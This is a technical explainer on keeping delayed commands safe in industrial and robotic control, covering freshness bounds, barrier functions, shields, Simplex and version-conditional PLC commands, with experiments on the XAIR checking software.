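Many actions can be corrected midway. A robot arm that takes four seconds to carry a part can stop after one, so the plan behind the movement can be fairly old if a fast control loop monitors the path. The delay that matters is then the loop's. A breaker, a stamping press or a gripper dropping its load can't be corrected midway, because the action is complete almost as soon as it starts. All protection must therefore come before the action is triggered, and the bound must cover the whole time from the last measurement to the effect. This makes a slow planner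 much more acceptable when it directs a robot arm through a fast control loop than when it triggers a breaker directly, even if the data are equally old.

A fallback has to suit the machine's state at the time, and sometimes that means an immediate action such as braking or isolating part of a switchyard. Doing nothing works for a conveyor that is standing still, and for a generator before the closing signal, which can wait until the voltages align again. Once a slow breaker has started to close, however, doing nothing lets it connect the generator out of phase. Similarly, a car whose gap has become unsafe can't keep its speed while it waits for better information. Under the RSS rules it must brake, and only a car that is already standing may satisfy them by staying where it is.

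The fallback can open the neighbouring breakers by mistake, which cuts off part of the switchyard. Gross and colleagues accept this risk because a bad closing could do much more damage.

### When to release a command

The worst-case bound gives a yes or no. Where it can't, because nobody knows the maximum rate or because the data are too old for the bound to hold, the decision to release a command becomes a trade-off. Let p be the probability that a precondition has changed by the time of the effect, and q the probability that remains if the controller checks again first. L is the loss if the action goes ahead after a change, and C is the cost of the check, including the wait. Checking again is worthwhile if

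(p − q) × L > C

When the check happens just before the effect, q is close to zero and the rule becomes p × L > C, so the break-even probability is C/L.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 580-megawatt generator, the size of those at Pleasant Prairie, turns with a slip of 0.1 Hz. The voltages align every 10 seconds, so waiting for the next alignment delays about 1.6 megawatt-hours of output, worth $80 at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The 1992 incident cost the owner an estimated $270,000. Waiting to avoid a loss of that size is worthwhile if the chance of a bad closing is above 0.03%. Gross and colleagues also estimate that serious damage could have cost up to $5 million for repairs and $25 million for replacement power. For a loss of $30 million, the threshold falls to one in 375,000.

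When mistakes are cheap, whether to check again depends more on the plant. Suppose that sending a job to a machine that is no longer idle costs $500 in rework, and checking again costs $2. Checking then saves money on average if the probability that the machine is no longer idle exceeds 0.4%. In D'Agati and colleagues' job-shop log, the one-minute rate is 0.13% for decisions spread evenly over idle time, which gives an expected loss of $0.65. For decisions made just as a machine falls idle, the rate is 14% and the expected loss is $70. Checking again therefore wastes money for the evenly spread decisions but is clearly worthwhile for the others, even though the delay and the machines are the same.

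The rule is hard to apply because few plants have the records needed to estimate p, which depends on how long the condition usually lasts. Waiting helps only if it ends with a new measurement, since otherwise it just makes the data older. In an emergency, the harm from waiting can grow so fast that it outweighs the benefit of a check, as it did during Uber's one-second suppression of braking. Where people could be hurt, a fixed interlock is better, because the rule would permit a dangerous action whenever stopping is expensive enough. The calculation is suitable when only time and equipment are at stake.

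### Predicting the state at the moment of effect

A controller can calculate where the plant will be when a command takes effect. It starts from the latest measurement and projects forward through the delay, using a model of the plant and the commands it has already sent. If a car is driving 6 metres per second faster than the car ahead and its commands take 1.2 seconds to act, the gap will shrink by 7.2 metres during the delay at constant speeds. The controller chooses its command for that shorter gap. If it uses a delay of only 0.6 seconds in the calculation, it overestimates the gap by 3.6 metres.

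The same idea has a precise form in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The standard model there is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A delay breaks this property. If a robot decides every 0.1 seconds and its commands take 0.3 seconds to act, three commands are always on their way. The last observed position doesn't reveal whether those three will move the robot forward or stop it. The remedy is to include them in the state:

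x = (s, a₁, …, a_Δ)

where s is the last observed state and the a's are the actions whose outcomes the program has not yet observed. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits proofs from 1987 and 1992 with showing that this turns a process with a constant delay back into an ordinary one. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that a program choosing actions in the enlarged process obtains the same sequence of states and rewards as it would in the delayed one.

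The enlarged state makes the limits of control explicit. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) explains that the oldest queued action runs in the next step whatever the program chooses now. The method can also need much more computation, since ten possible actions and a delay of five steps turn every original state into 100,000. Newer methods, such as the one in *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025), learn to forecast the present state.

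The proof for a constant delay does not carry over to one that varies. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) keeps at least as many past actions as there are steps in the longest possible delay. It improves on this by also recording the delays, which gives the program the age of its observation. Observations can also arrive out of order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), the program receives the state from step 3 before the one from step 2. Because its model requires observations in order, at step 4 it still bases its decision on the state from step 1, even though it has already received the state from step 3.

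These proofs guarantee that the program can look for the best decisions on average, given the delay, but not that it will avoid unsafe states. If the reward for speed is high enough, the decisions that maximise the average reward may occasionally cause a collision.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function does aim at a safety guarantee. It is a formula, h, that measures how far the plant is from its safety limit. It is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The controller may use only commands that satisfy

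dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0. In the simplest version, α(h) equals h per second, so a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1. At the limit it may not shrink at all.

With a delay, the condition has to hold at the predicted state, because the present state no longer depends on the new command. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) proves that this approach is safe, assuming the commands already sent keep the plant safe until the first new one takes effect. The controller can't change anything in that interval, so the guarantee does not cover a plant that is already heading for an accident when the controller takes over.

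In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) added limits on the command itself. A late controller often needs to brake harder, and two rules can conflict even if each could be obeyed alone. For example, the distance rule may require more braking than the car is allowed to use. Kiss and colleagues derived a condition under which there is always a command that satisfies both rules.

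In one simulation, a car followed another with a delay of 1.2 seconds. It started 105 metres behind at 20 metres per second, with a target speed of 24, while the car ahead drove at a steady 14. The minimum allowed distance was the sum of the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds, the distance it needs to slow to the other car's speed, and 3 metres. At the start, this came to about 48 metres. With a controller that ignored the delay, the car broke both the distance limit and the acceleration limit. With a controller that correctly predicted the car's motion during the delay, it kept to both limits and braked just as it would have without a delay, but 1.2 seconds later. When the prediction was based on a delay of 0.6 seconds, the car broke the distance limit again.

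Kiss and colleagues then added an extra margin that is largest near the limit, and the car kept to both limits despite the wrong delay. The theorem behind this requires a known bound on the effect of the prediction error. If the error is small enough compared with the extra margin, the original limit holds. Otherwise the theorem guarantees only a wider limit, which includes states the designer wanted to exclude. The evidence comes from only one simulated scenario, in which the leading car never changes speed. A real leading car could brake during the 1.2 seconds, and the prediction would then be wrong even if the delay were known exactly.

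### Shields and backup controllers

A shield handles other agents more directly. Control is modeled as a game in which the machine and its surroundings take turns, and the surroundings can make the worst moves the model permits. Before operation, an algorithm computes the states from which the machine can avoid an accident forever and the actions that keep it in those states. During operation, the shield allows those actions and replaces any others.

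If observations arrive late, the machine doesn't know exactly where it is in the game. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) therefore builds the delay into the game and calculates actions that remain safe despite it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this method, defines a state's "controllability" as the longest delay under which the state still counts as safe. This works like a validity window that depends on the situation. For example, a car on an empty road can rely on old data for longer than one near a crossing. The shields were tested in a driving simulator on avoiding collisions with pedestrians and between cars at junctions.

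The delay can vary as long as it stays below the worst case assumed in the game. The shield has to allow for that worst case even when the data are fresh, which makes it more cautious. The guarantee covers only the moves in the model. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* leaves continuous time and performance in probabilistic environments to future work.

The Simplex architecture avoids the need to verify the main controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), control switches to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026)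 recommends the design for systems with learned components, which are often too complex to verify completely.

Its proof depends on the backup controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which that controller can bring the system back to stable operation. The monitor must switch to the backup while the system is still inside this region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a cautious estimate of the region restricts the main controller more than necessary. Their system for mobile robots calculates the region during operation and chooses among several backups. It stayed safe when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples.

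The simple bound applies to the monitor too. Suppose a backup can recover a robot that is up to 0.5 metres off its path, and the robot can stray sideways at 1 metre per second (invented figures). If the monitor's data are 0.1 seconds old when it switches, it has to switch when the measured deviation reaches 0.4 metres. If the data are 1 second old, there is no safe switching point and the main controller should never run. This design tolerates a slow planner but not a slow monitor, so the monitor should run close to the machine rather than on a distant server.

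### Changes without a maximum rate

All of these calculations need some limit on what can happen during the delay. Tank levels and phase angles have such a limit, but the mode of a conveyor line doesn't, since a pause takes it from RUN to stopped in a single step. No finite rate v describes this change, so no positive data age is short enough to satisfy the simplest bound. Predicting the state doesn't help, because the plant's equations don't include the operator's decision to press the button. A delayed decision process can include the probability of a pause, but this only improves the average result. For a barrier function, the pause is an error larger than the bound in the theorem.

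A person entering a robot's work area can be easier to deal with, because people have a maximum speed. If nobody approaches faster than 2 metres per second and the data will be 1.5 seconds old by the time the robot can stop, a clear zone of 3 metres is enough (again with invented figures). However, the sensors must cover the whole zone. If a shelf inside it hides someone, the sensors will not detect that person until they step out. A shield can allow for this if its model includes the possibility that a person appears at any hidden spot, but the robot will then have to move slowly past every shelf. Simplex needs a backup that can stop the robot in time from wherever it is when the person appears.

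Designers can also modify the plant to limit what can change during a delay. If a gate stays locked until the robot has stopped, a person has to request entry, and the machine has time to stop before they enter. A pause button can't impose a similar wait, because an operator who presses it wants the line to stop at once. In that case, the controller has to reread the line's mode just before it acts, preferably from the PLC that controls the mode.

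## What a check before release can and cannot guarantee

A pause can come at any moment, so no worst-case bound covers it. But if pauses have a typical frequency, we can calculate how often a decision remains in effect when the condition it relied on no longer holds.

### The freshness ceiling

Merimi and colleagues assume that a fact changes at a constant rate r, so that a change is equally likely in every second, however long the fact has already held. The chance of no change during a time τ is then exp(−rτ). The fact still holds at the effect if it hasn't changed since the sensors last confirmed it, which is the data age. If F is the part of the data age before the decision and G is the execution gap, then

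P(fact holds at the effect) = exp(−rF) × exp(−rG) ≤ exp(−rG)

Better sensors can at most raise the first factor to one. Merimi and colleagues call the second factor the freshness ceiling. If an operator pauses the line once an hour on average and the execution gap is ten minutes, the ceiling is exp(−1/6), or 85%, even if the planner knows the exact state of the line when it decides. If the data are already five minutes old at the decision, the chance that they still hold at execution falls to 78%. When an action relies on several facts that change independently, their rates of change add up. For three facts that each change once an hour on average, the ceiling over the same ten-minute gap is 61%.

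In the proof, a fact "holds" only if it has not changed at all since the last confirmation, so a line that stopped and restarted counts as changed. If pauses last five minutes on average and also end at a constant rate, the probability that the line is in RUN mode after ten minutes is about 93%, but the probability that it has run without interruption is 85%. The difference is the probability that the line has stopped and is running again.

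Merimi and colleagues concede that real facts change in bursts. In the job-shop log analysed by D'Agati and colleagues, 14% of decisions were out of date a minute after a machine fell idle. At a constant rate, that share would grow to more than 99.9% within an hour, but the actual figure was 43%. For decisions spread evenly over idle time, the same extrapolation gives 7.5% against an actual 5.4%, which is close enough for planning. A constant rate is also wrong for scheduled events. If the shift ends at 14:00, a decision made at 13:55 with a ten-minute gap will be executed after the shift ends, but one made at noon with the same gap will not. Engineers who use the formula should therefore estimate r from the times when the planner actually makes its decisions.

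### Checking a copy of the state

Only information that arrives after the decision can reduce the remaining risk. In D'Agati and colleagues' system, the planner sends an "action intent", a command with its decision time, expiry time and preconditions. Their software, XAIR, validates the intent against a replica of the plant's state in a central store, and a gateway repeats the comparison just before it releases the command. Neither check can detect a pause that reaches the store after the gateway's comparison.

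A faster check shortens this unprotected interval but can't remove it. Chandy and Misra proved the general result in *How Processes Learn* (1985), for computers that communicate only by sending messages. The line might still be running, or the operator might have just paused it, with the message about the pause still on its way. The checking software has received the same messages in both cases, so if it releases the restart in the first, it also releases it in the second.

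Chandy and Misra add that the owner of a condition can change it only if the owner knows that the other computer is unsure of it. The gateway could therefore be certain of the line's mode only if the PLC had committed to keeping that mode until the belt started, which would require the PLC to ignore the pause button during that time.

The unprotected interval between the check and the action has no dependable upper limit. Kleppmann (2016), writing about locks in distributed software, describes a program that confirms its permission is still valid and then freezes before it acts. Automatic memory clean-up has occasionally frozen programs for several minutes, and in an incident at GitHub the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. A gateway that usually takes two milliseconds can suffer the same delays.

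The average risk per command may still be tiny. If violations occur at a rate r and the unprotected interval lasts u seconds, the check misses a violation in about r × u of all commands. With one pause an hour and an interval of 20 milliseconds, this is one restart in 180,000. A plant that restarts conveyors a thousand times a day would see about two cases a year. That may be acceptable for a belt carrying empty boxes, but not for a restart that moves an arm toward a person. The estimate is too low if operators tend to press pause just when a restart is due.

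### What an atomic commit adds

A central store can determine the exact order of events. In XAIR's "atomic" mode, the store compares the state version, checks the intent's age and records the authorisation in a single operation, and no other update can run during that operation. Every relevant change therefore comes either before the operation, in which case the store refuses the authorisation, or after it.

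Suppose the store records the authorisation at 9.250 seconds and a pause at 9.270, and the belt starts at 9.300. The record proves that the pause came after the authorisation, but the belt still starts because the command was already on its way. The atomic commit doesn't shorten the unprotected interval.

The benefit is a reliable log, which software can search for authorisations that a later change invalidated. A component that reads commands from the log can also check each one against the state again before applying it, and can recognise a command it has already applied, for example after a crash.

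The log is accurate only for the order in which updates reached the store. If the PLC registers a pause at 9.245 and the message reaches the store at 9.255, an authorisation at 9.250 comes before the pause in the log, although the line had already stopped. The order also depends on having a single primary store. If a backup takes over without the latest updates, it can authorise a command based on an old state.

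### Checking in the controller's own cycle

If the PLC's program checks the line's mode and starts the belt in the same scan, the mode can't change between the two steps. A pause read in an earlier scan blocks the start, and one first read in the next scan stops the belt again about 10 milliseconds later, at the scan rate D'Agati and colleagues used. This removes the unprotected interval for every condition the PLC itself controls, but a button press still has no effect until the PLC reads it.

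The PLC can make this check in two ways. An interlock tests whether the preconditions hold at that moment. A version-conditional command carries the version number that the gateway read, and the PLC executes the command only if its own number still matches. Web servers do the same when they accept an edit only if the page hasn't changed since the user opened it. In D'Agati and colleagues' design, the planner never contacts the PLC, so the command has to carry the expected version all the way to the PLC.

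The two checks give different results when a change has been reversed. If an operator pauses the line and resumes it before the command arrives, the interlock starts the belt because the line is in RUN mode. The version-conditional command fails because the pause and the resumption each advanced the version.

Refusing a command can be justified even when all its preconditions hold, because preconditions often stand in for something harder to measure. D'Agati and colleagues mention a guard door that someone opens and closes while a command waits. A person may now be standing behind the closed door. For a ventilation fan, a short interruption in a precondition probably makes no difference, and an interlock would be enough. D'Agati and colleagues leave this choice to the operator's policy.

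### What a version should cover

A version can cover everything in the store, only the values that the action reads, or only whether the action's preconditions are true. In the following example, adapted from D'Agati and colleagues, the preconditions are that the line is in RUN mode and the pressure in a press is below 250. Each version is the number of the latest update that affects what it covers.

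| Event | Version of everything | Version of the values read | Version of the preconditions' truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 100 | 97 | 92 |
| Another machine reports its temperature | 101 | 97 | 92 |
| Pressure rises from 180 to 190 | 102 | 102 | 92 |
| Operator pauses the line | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| Operator resumes the line | 104 | 104 | 104 |

If the last check comes right after the temperature report, the version of everything has changed, so a gateway that compares this version refuses a valid command. If the check comes after the rise in pressure, the version of the values read has changed too, although the pressure of 190 is still well below the limit. Only the version of the preconditions' truth is unchanged. If the check comes after the resumption, comparing any of the three versions blocks the command, but a check without a version lets it through because both preconditions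 are true again.

The narrowest version requires the most work from the store, which must re-evaluate every registered precondition that reads an updated value. This version also fails if the intermediate state never reaches the store. If the PLC reports its mode once a second, the store may not record a half-second pause, although a counter inside the PLC would still advance.

The widest version blocks the command even when the planner did not declare the condition that changed, as long as the store records that condition. A narrower version causes fewer needless refusals but makes safety depend more on the list of preconditions.

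### The cost in refused commands

Suppose that λ updates per second advance the version, at random moments, and that Δ seconds pass between the validation and the last check. On average, λΔ updates arrive in this time, and the chance that none arrives is exp(−λΔ). The gateway therefore refuses a valid command with probability

P(refusal) = 1 − exp(−λΔ)

| Updates per second | Delay of 1 ms | Delay of 10 ms | Delay of 100 ms |
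|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The formula has the same form as the freshness ceiling because both give the chance of a change within an interval, but here most of the changes are harmless. If the updates come at regular intervals, the probability is λΔ, up to one. A sensor that reports exactly every 10 milliseconds would block every command whose check takes 10 milliseconds.

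At a refusal rate of 63%, a command needs 2.7 attempts on average, which is tolerable if each attempt only repeats the validation. If the planner has to decide again after each refusal, each one adds another second of inference. With 100 updates a second and a delay of 100 milliseconds, a command needs about 22,000 attempts on average, so it would practically never run.

A narrower version greatly lowers λ. If the command depends only on a line mode that changes once an hour, a 10-millisecond delay causes about three refusals per million commands. The version's scope matters most where the check is slow, such as on a small processor or over a long network connection.

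### Expiry times and clock error

A version reveals only changes that some component has recorded. An expiry time also reduces the risk from unrecorded changes by limiting the execution gap. The freshness ceiling can be used to choose the expiry time. To keep the ceiling at or above 99% for a fact that changes once an hour, the gap must be no longer than −ln(0.99) hours, or about 36 seconds. In D'Agati and colleagues' scheme, the planner sets a maximum age for the validation and can set another for the release.

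An expiry time can't replace the other checks, since an operator can pause the line a millisecond after the decision. The expiry time must also be longer than the network's normal delay, or the gateway will refuse every command.

The gateway calculates the age of a decision by comparing its own clock with the time stamp from the planner's machine. If the clocks differ by at most ε, the gateway must reject measured ages above d − ε to guarantee a true age of at most d. With an expiry time of 5 seconds and clocks that agree to within 50 milliseconds, the limit is 4.95 seconds. But the gateway can't verify ε. It can reject a time stamp too far in the future, but this reveals only some errors. A clock that lost time as fast as the one in the Patriot battery at Dhahran would exceed the 50-millisecond allowance after about 15 hours.

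Clocks can also jump. Kleppmann describes a time server or an administrator correcting a machine's clock by minutes, which makes a permission expire far too early or too late. He argues that distributed software should rely on counters for correctness and use timeouts only to avoid waiting forever. This is good advice for states that a version covers, but a machine that depends on unrecorded conditions still needs a time limit.

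The expiry time normally applies at the last check, so a command that passes at 4.94 seconds may take effect after 5.2 seconds, by which time it has expired. The store can leave a margin for the time the command takes to reach the controller, or the controller can check the deadline itself if it has a suitable clock.

### Conditions for a version-conditional command

D'Agati and colleagues state five assumptions under which a version-conditional command can't cause a stale effect on state that the controller owns:

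- Only the controller writes that state. If a maintenance tool writes the line's mode directly into memory, the version may stay the same.
- The version advances whenever a value that the preconditions read changes. Ideally, nothing else advances it.
- The replica stores each state together with its own version. Otherwise, the gateway might read an old RUN together with the version number of the later pause, and the controller would accept the command.
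- The controller never reuses a version number while a command could still carry it, even after a restart.
- The check and the effect take place in the same scan, where the effect means the start of the action.

The guarantee follows logically from these assumptions, so it depends on whether a plant meets them. The fourth assumption is easy to break. The counter in D'Agati and colleagues' PLC program resets to zero after a restart and overflows after about 327 seconds, so an old command could match a reused number. This didn't affect their experiments, because no controller restarted and the deadlines were much shorter than 327 seconds. For a working plant, they recommend adding a second number that increases at every restart and using a counter too large to overflow within the longest deadline.

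### Commands that depend on several owners

If the conveyor's restart also depends on the product variant, which the factory's scheduling system manages, the PLC can compare versions only for the line's mode. The variant could still change before the restart without the PLC detecting it.

Waiting for the other system to confirm the variant narrows the gap but delays the response. In *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems*, Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023) relate how far one machine's copy lags behind another's to how long the machine takes to respond. Both depend on latency, which in their definition includes network delay, computing time and clock error. In a simple case with two machines, if updates take 60 milliseconds to arrive and the PLC can use a copy that is 20 milliseconds behind, it must wait 40 milliseconds before responding. If the connection fails, either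 the wait or the lag becomes unlimited. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) presents a centralised coordination mechanism that limits the lag but may wait forever, and a decentralised one that responds in time but lets the lag grow.

Whether a system should wait when the network slows down depends on the action. Lee and colleagues describe driverless cars that share a crossing without traffic lights. All the cars must agree on which of them are in the crossing before another enters, so they should wait if the network slows down. Starting a conveyor is similar, since a late start usually does no harm beyond the delay.

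Even if the systems agree perfectly at the moment of the check, the scheduling system could switch the variant right afterwards. To rule this out, it would have to hold the variant until the belt had started. That requires a distributed transaction, in which several systems commit to a change together, and D'Agati and colleagues don't provide one. The hold would also need an expiry time in case the PLC crashes, which brings back the problem with clocks.

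Kleppmann's remedy for expired permissions is a "fencing token", a number that increases with each new permission. In his example, a program with token 33 freezes, its permission expires, and a second program writes to the storage server with token 34. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the server rejects it because 33 is lower than 34. This protects a file from conflicting writers, but it is weaker for machines because the server still accepts the expired token 33 if no command with token 34 has arrived. A version-conditional command can be rejected without a competing command, because the pause itself advances the version.

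Giving one controller ownership of both conditions is often simpler. The scheduling system would then request a variant change, and the PLC would make the change and advance its version. This closes the gap for the restart, but the scheduling system can no longer change the variant on its own.

### Stops

A gateway should refuse a start command when a check fails or can't be completed, but it shouldn't apply the same rule to a stop. If the store is offline or the command has expired, stopping the conveyor is usually still right. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about a car whose automatic braking depends on a slow vision system. When the driver presses the brake pedal, the car should brake immediately, without waiting for the vision system.

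D'Agati and colleagues therefore let the operator assign each type of action to a class. XAIR passes a well-formed stop without checking its preconditions or age, even when the store is unavailable. The planner can't choose the class, so it can't label a restart as a stop. These rules cover ordinary stops, such as a planner halting a station. Emergency stops use a separate safety controller and never go through XAIR.

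A stop must also cancel earlier start commands that have not yet been carried out. Suppose the planner decides at 0 seconds to restart the belt, a supervisor stops the station at 3 seconds, and the restart command reaches its last check at 5 seconds. Without further protection, the belt could start again two seconds after the stop. XAIR therefore records the time of each stop and adds a precondition to every command other than a stop for the same machine, which is that the latest stop must not have come after the decision. The restart decided at 0 seconds fails this test, but one decided at 6 seconds can pass.

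The check also relies on the clocks. If the planner's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast, a restart decided 20 milliseconds before the stop will appear newer than the stop. A restart that has already passed its last check can also take effect after the stop, unless the stop advances a version that the controller compares. If XAIR fails to record the time, it still sends the stop, so the machine halts but earlier starts remain valid. This is better than holding back the stop.

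The exemption should depend on an action's effect, not its name. Stopping a cooling pump can be dangerous, and an operator who put that command in the stop class would remove every check on it. If the operator forgets to put a real stop in that class, the gateway may refuse it.

### Conditions that nobody declared

Even a strict check in the controller, which compares a version and refuses the command in case of doubt, covers only the conditions on its list. If the planner leaves out the line's mode, the restart passes after a pause because no listed condition has changed. Using the widest version would help with conditions in the store, but it would also cause the many refusals calculated above.

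D'Agati and colleagues let the operator list mandatory preconditions for each type of action. XAIR adds these to every matching command, and the planner can't remove them. A rule that every restart requires RUN mode then applies even if the language model omits it. This is a substantial improvement, because a safety engineer can review one list for all restarts instead of trusting each decision separately.

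The operator still has to think of each condition in advance, and a dependency can be remote. In Merimi and colleagues' example, a restaurant has to close because of a power cut at a substation that supplies its district, but the substation appears nowhere in the request or the restaurant's description. Similarly, a gripper in a factory may depend on a compressor in another building. Access to the list of conditions must also be secure, since anyone who can edit the list can delete a condition.

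Some conditions are hard to express even when the operator knows them. XAIR can only compare stored values with fixed ones, and every comparison must hold. For a rule such as "nobody has entered the cell in the last ten seconds", another component must first calculate a value that XAIR can compare. If no sensor detects a person behind a pallet, the store has no value to compare.

D'Agati and colleagues claim only that XAIR confirms that the declared and mandatory conditions hold at the last check. It doesn't show that the list of conditions is complete or that the movement is physically safe, so the safety controllers must still handle force limits, protected zones around the robot and certified stops. It also can't detect that a decision was wrong from the start. If the planner picks the wrong part while the line is running and the gripper is open, every version matches and the command goes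 through.

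## Experiments on industrial controllers

A check on a replica necessarily leaves an unprotected interval. D'Agati and colleagues experimented on the conveyor example, with XAIR as the checking software, to measure how long this interval lasts on a given network and how many valid commands a stricter check refuses.

### The test setups

In a typical trial, a program submitted a command to restart the conveyor, which had to pass XAIR's validation and the gateway's check on its way to the controller. The controller was usually a program that imitated a PLC. It owned the line's mode and reported each change to the store afterwards. The researchers arranged these components in several ways:

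- Single host: everything ran on one server.
- Distributed: each component ran in its own container on that server, with about half a millisecond of artificial delay on each network interface.
- Local network: a Raspberry Pi held the store and XAIR, and an Apple computer on the same Wi-Fi held the gateway and the controller.
- Wide area: the server and the Apple computer communicated over a long-distance connection.
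- Embedded boards: the store, XAIR and the gateway shared one small board, without a controller.
- OpenPLC: a software PLC that runs standard PLC programs replaced the imitation on the single host.

The researchers defined the correct answer before each run. For example, if the script pauses the line right after preparing a restart, the gateway must not release that restart. In the tests with a controller, they judged each command by the controller's mode in the scan that executed it. Executing a command while the line was paused counted as a stale effect, and a pause after that scan counted as harmless. They also sent every gate valid commands, so that a gate could not succeed by refusing everything.

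The controller's design guaranteed some of the results. A controller that checks its own mode in the same scan that starts the belt can't start the belt on a line it has already paused. Finding zero such starts confirms only that the software works as designed and that valid commands still get through. D'Agati and colleagues call these conformance tests and distinguish them from measurements, whose outcomes the design did not determine.

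### Which copy the gate reads

A pause before the release is the easiest change to catch. Each gate received 100 restarts with such a pause and 100 without. Sending commands unchecked or checking only their age released every outdated restart. The gates that evaluated the preconditions stopped every outdated restart and passed every valid one. When the researchers left the line's mode out of the preconditions, XAIR released the restart after every pause. Making the mode a mandatory precondition blocked all of these releases.

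In another test, a remote program changed the state up to half a second before the command arrived. A gate that used a local copy of the state without updates released every outdated command. A gate whose copy was updated by notifications released outdated commands only when they arrived before the notification. XAIR and a gate that read the store each time released no outdated commands. Among the gates that evaluated preconditions, the one without updates was the fastest and XAIR was the slowest.

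### A pause after the check

The median interval between the gateway's check and the release was 1 to 2 milliseconds in the distributed setup and about 4 milliseconds on the embedded boards. An atomic commit did not shorten it. None of the injected changes occurred during this short interval, so the test did not measure the effects of a change within it.

The interval is longer when the controller owns the state, because the replica lags and the command must wait for the controller's next scan. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore paused the line at the controller up to 200 milliseconds after submitting the restart. In some trials they also resumed it shortly afterwards. The table shows the results for the distributed setup, where every command first had to pass XAIR's validation and the gateway's check.

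| What the controller does with the command | Pause: executed on a paused line | Pause and resumption: executed on a paused line | Pause and resumption: executed after the line resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes it without a check (unconditional) | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Checks the preconditions (interlock) | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Compares the version (version-conditional) | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

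After a pause, 52% of the unconditional commands acted on a paused line, even though software had checked each one twice. The share was almost the same (569 of 1,100) when an atomic commit replaced the gateway's check. Both kinds of check in the controller prevented these stale effects without blocking any valid commands.

The zeros follow from the design, whereas the 567 is a measurement. It is not an estimate of the risk in a factory, because the researchers deliberately timed the pauses to fall close to the command. D'Agati and colleagues say that the result to carry over to other plants is the extent of the interval, which varied with the network:

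| Setup | When at least half of the pauses escaped the check | Unconditional commands executed on a paused line |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed | 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission | 567 of 1,100 |
| Local network | 20 to 40 milliseconds | 44 of 180 |
| Wide area | 160 to at least 200 milliseconds | 42 of 180 |

Pauses before these times usually reached the store soon enough for XAIR or the gateway to refuse the command. Pauses after the interval came when the belt was already running and stopped it as usual. Within the interval, the system missed up to 100% of the pauses in the distributed setup and up to 80% on the local network. The end of the wide-area interval is unknown because the researchers tried no pause later than 200 milliseconds.

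An operator can't see this interval. On the wide-area connection, pausing the line 50 milliseconds after the planner submits a restart probably prevents the restart, but if the operator pauses it 150 milliseconds later, the belt may start anyway.

The OpenPLC test checked whether these results were peculiar to the imitation controller. About one in six unconditional commands acted on a paused line. With the interlock or the version-conditional command, none of 180 did. The share for unconditional commands was smaller than on the imitation controller, but both shares depend on when the pauses fall, so the difference doesn't show that OpenPLC is safer. The "effect" in this test was a number that the program wrote to a register, so the test confirms how a software PLC orders its steps but not how a motor behaves.

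### Pause and resumption

The interlock executed 285 of 1,000 restarts when the pause had ended before the command arrived, while the version-conditional command refused all of them. Whether those 285 were errors depends on whether someone could have reached into the machine during the pause. The interlock prevented the 277 restarts that the unconditional command had carried out while the line was still paused.

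A separate test showed the same difference at the gateway. The researchers delayed the gateway's check while they paused and resumed the line. Gates that checked only the preconditions released all 250 commands, while gates that also compared a version released none. The results were the same on the local and wide-area networks, with 50 trials per gate on each.

One of these gates was Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, or software that answers requests by applying rules to stored data. With the preconditions alone, it released all 250 commands. Once the researchers gave it XAIR's versions, it released none. The versions therefore provide the protection without XAIR's own checking software, so a plant that already uses a policy engine could add versions to it. The engine was faster than XAIR, but it doesn't record what happened to each command after approval. It also reads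 a copy of the store, which adds another replica that can lag.

### The cost of a stricter check

In the distributed setup, a version that covered everything in the store made the gateway refuse 12% of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64% at 100. The embedded boards took about 9 or 10 milliseconds from validation to the last check and refused 95% to 99% of valid commands at the higher rate. Versions that covered only the values read, or only whether the preconditions held, caused no refusals in these tests.

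The formula's predicted refusal rates were within 7 percentage points of the measured rates in most setups and within 13 on the boards, where the predictions were usually too low. D'Agati and colleagues compared each result with whichever form of the formula fitted better, the one for random or the one for regular updates. This makes the formula look somewhat more accurate than it would be for an engineer who has to choose the form in advance.

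A version that covers only the values read can still cause unnecessary refusals when one of those values changes constantly. The researchers replayed a public recording from a hydraulic test rig, with updates every 10 milliseconds, and submitted commands that required the pressure to stay below a limit. The pressure never reached the limit, but it changed in almost every update. The gateway refused 37% of these commands, as many as when the version covered everything. It refused none when the version tracked whether the preconditions were true.

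That narrowest version puts more load on the store. With 10 registered preconditions, the store kept up with 100 updates a second, taking 2.3 milliseconds for each. With 1,000 preconditions it processed 53 a second, and with 10,000 only 4.9, at 206 milliseconds each. Reorganising the data raised the rate to 100 a second for 1,000 preconditions but only 10.8 for 10,000. If updates arrive faster than the store can apply them, the replica falls behind and the unprotected interval grows, so a version chosen to avoid needless refusals could miss real changes. D'Agati and colleagues measured the lag but not how many outdated commands it would let through.

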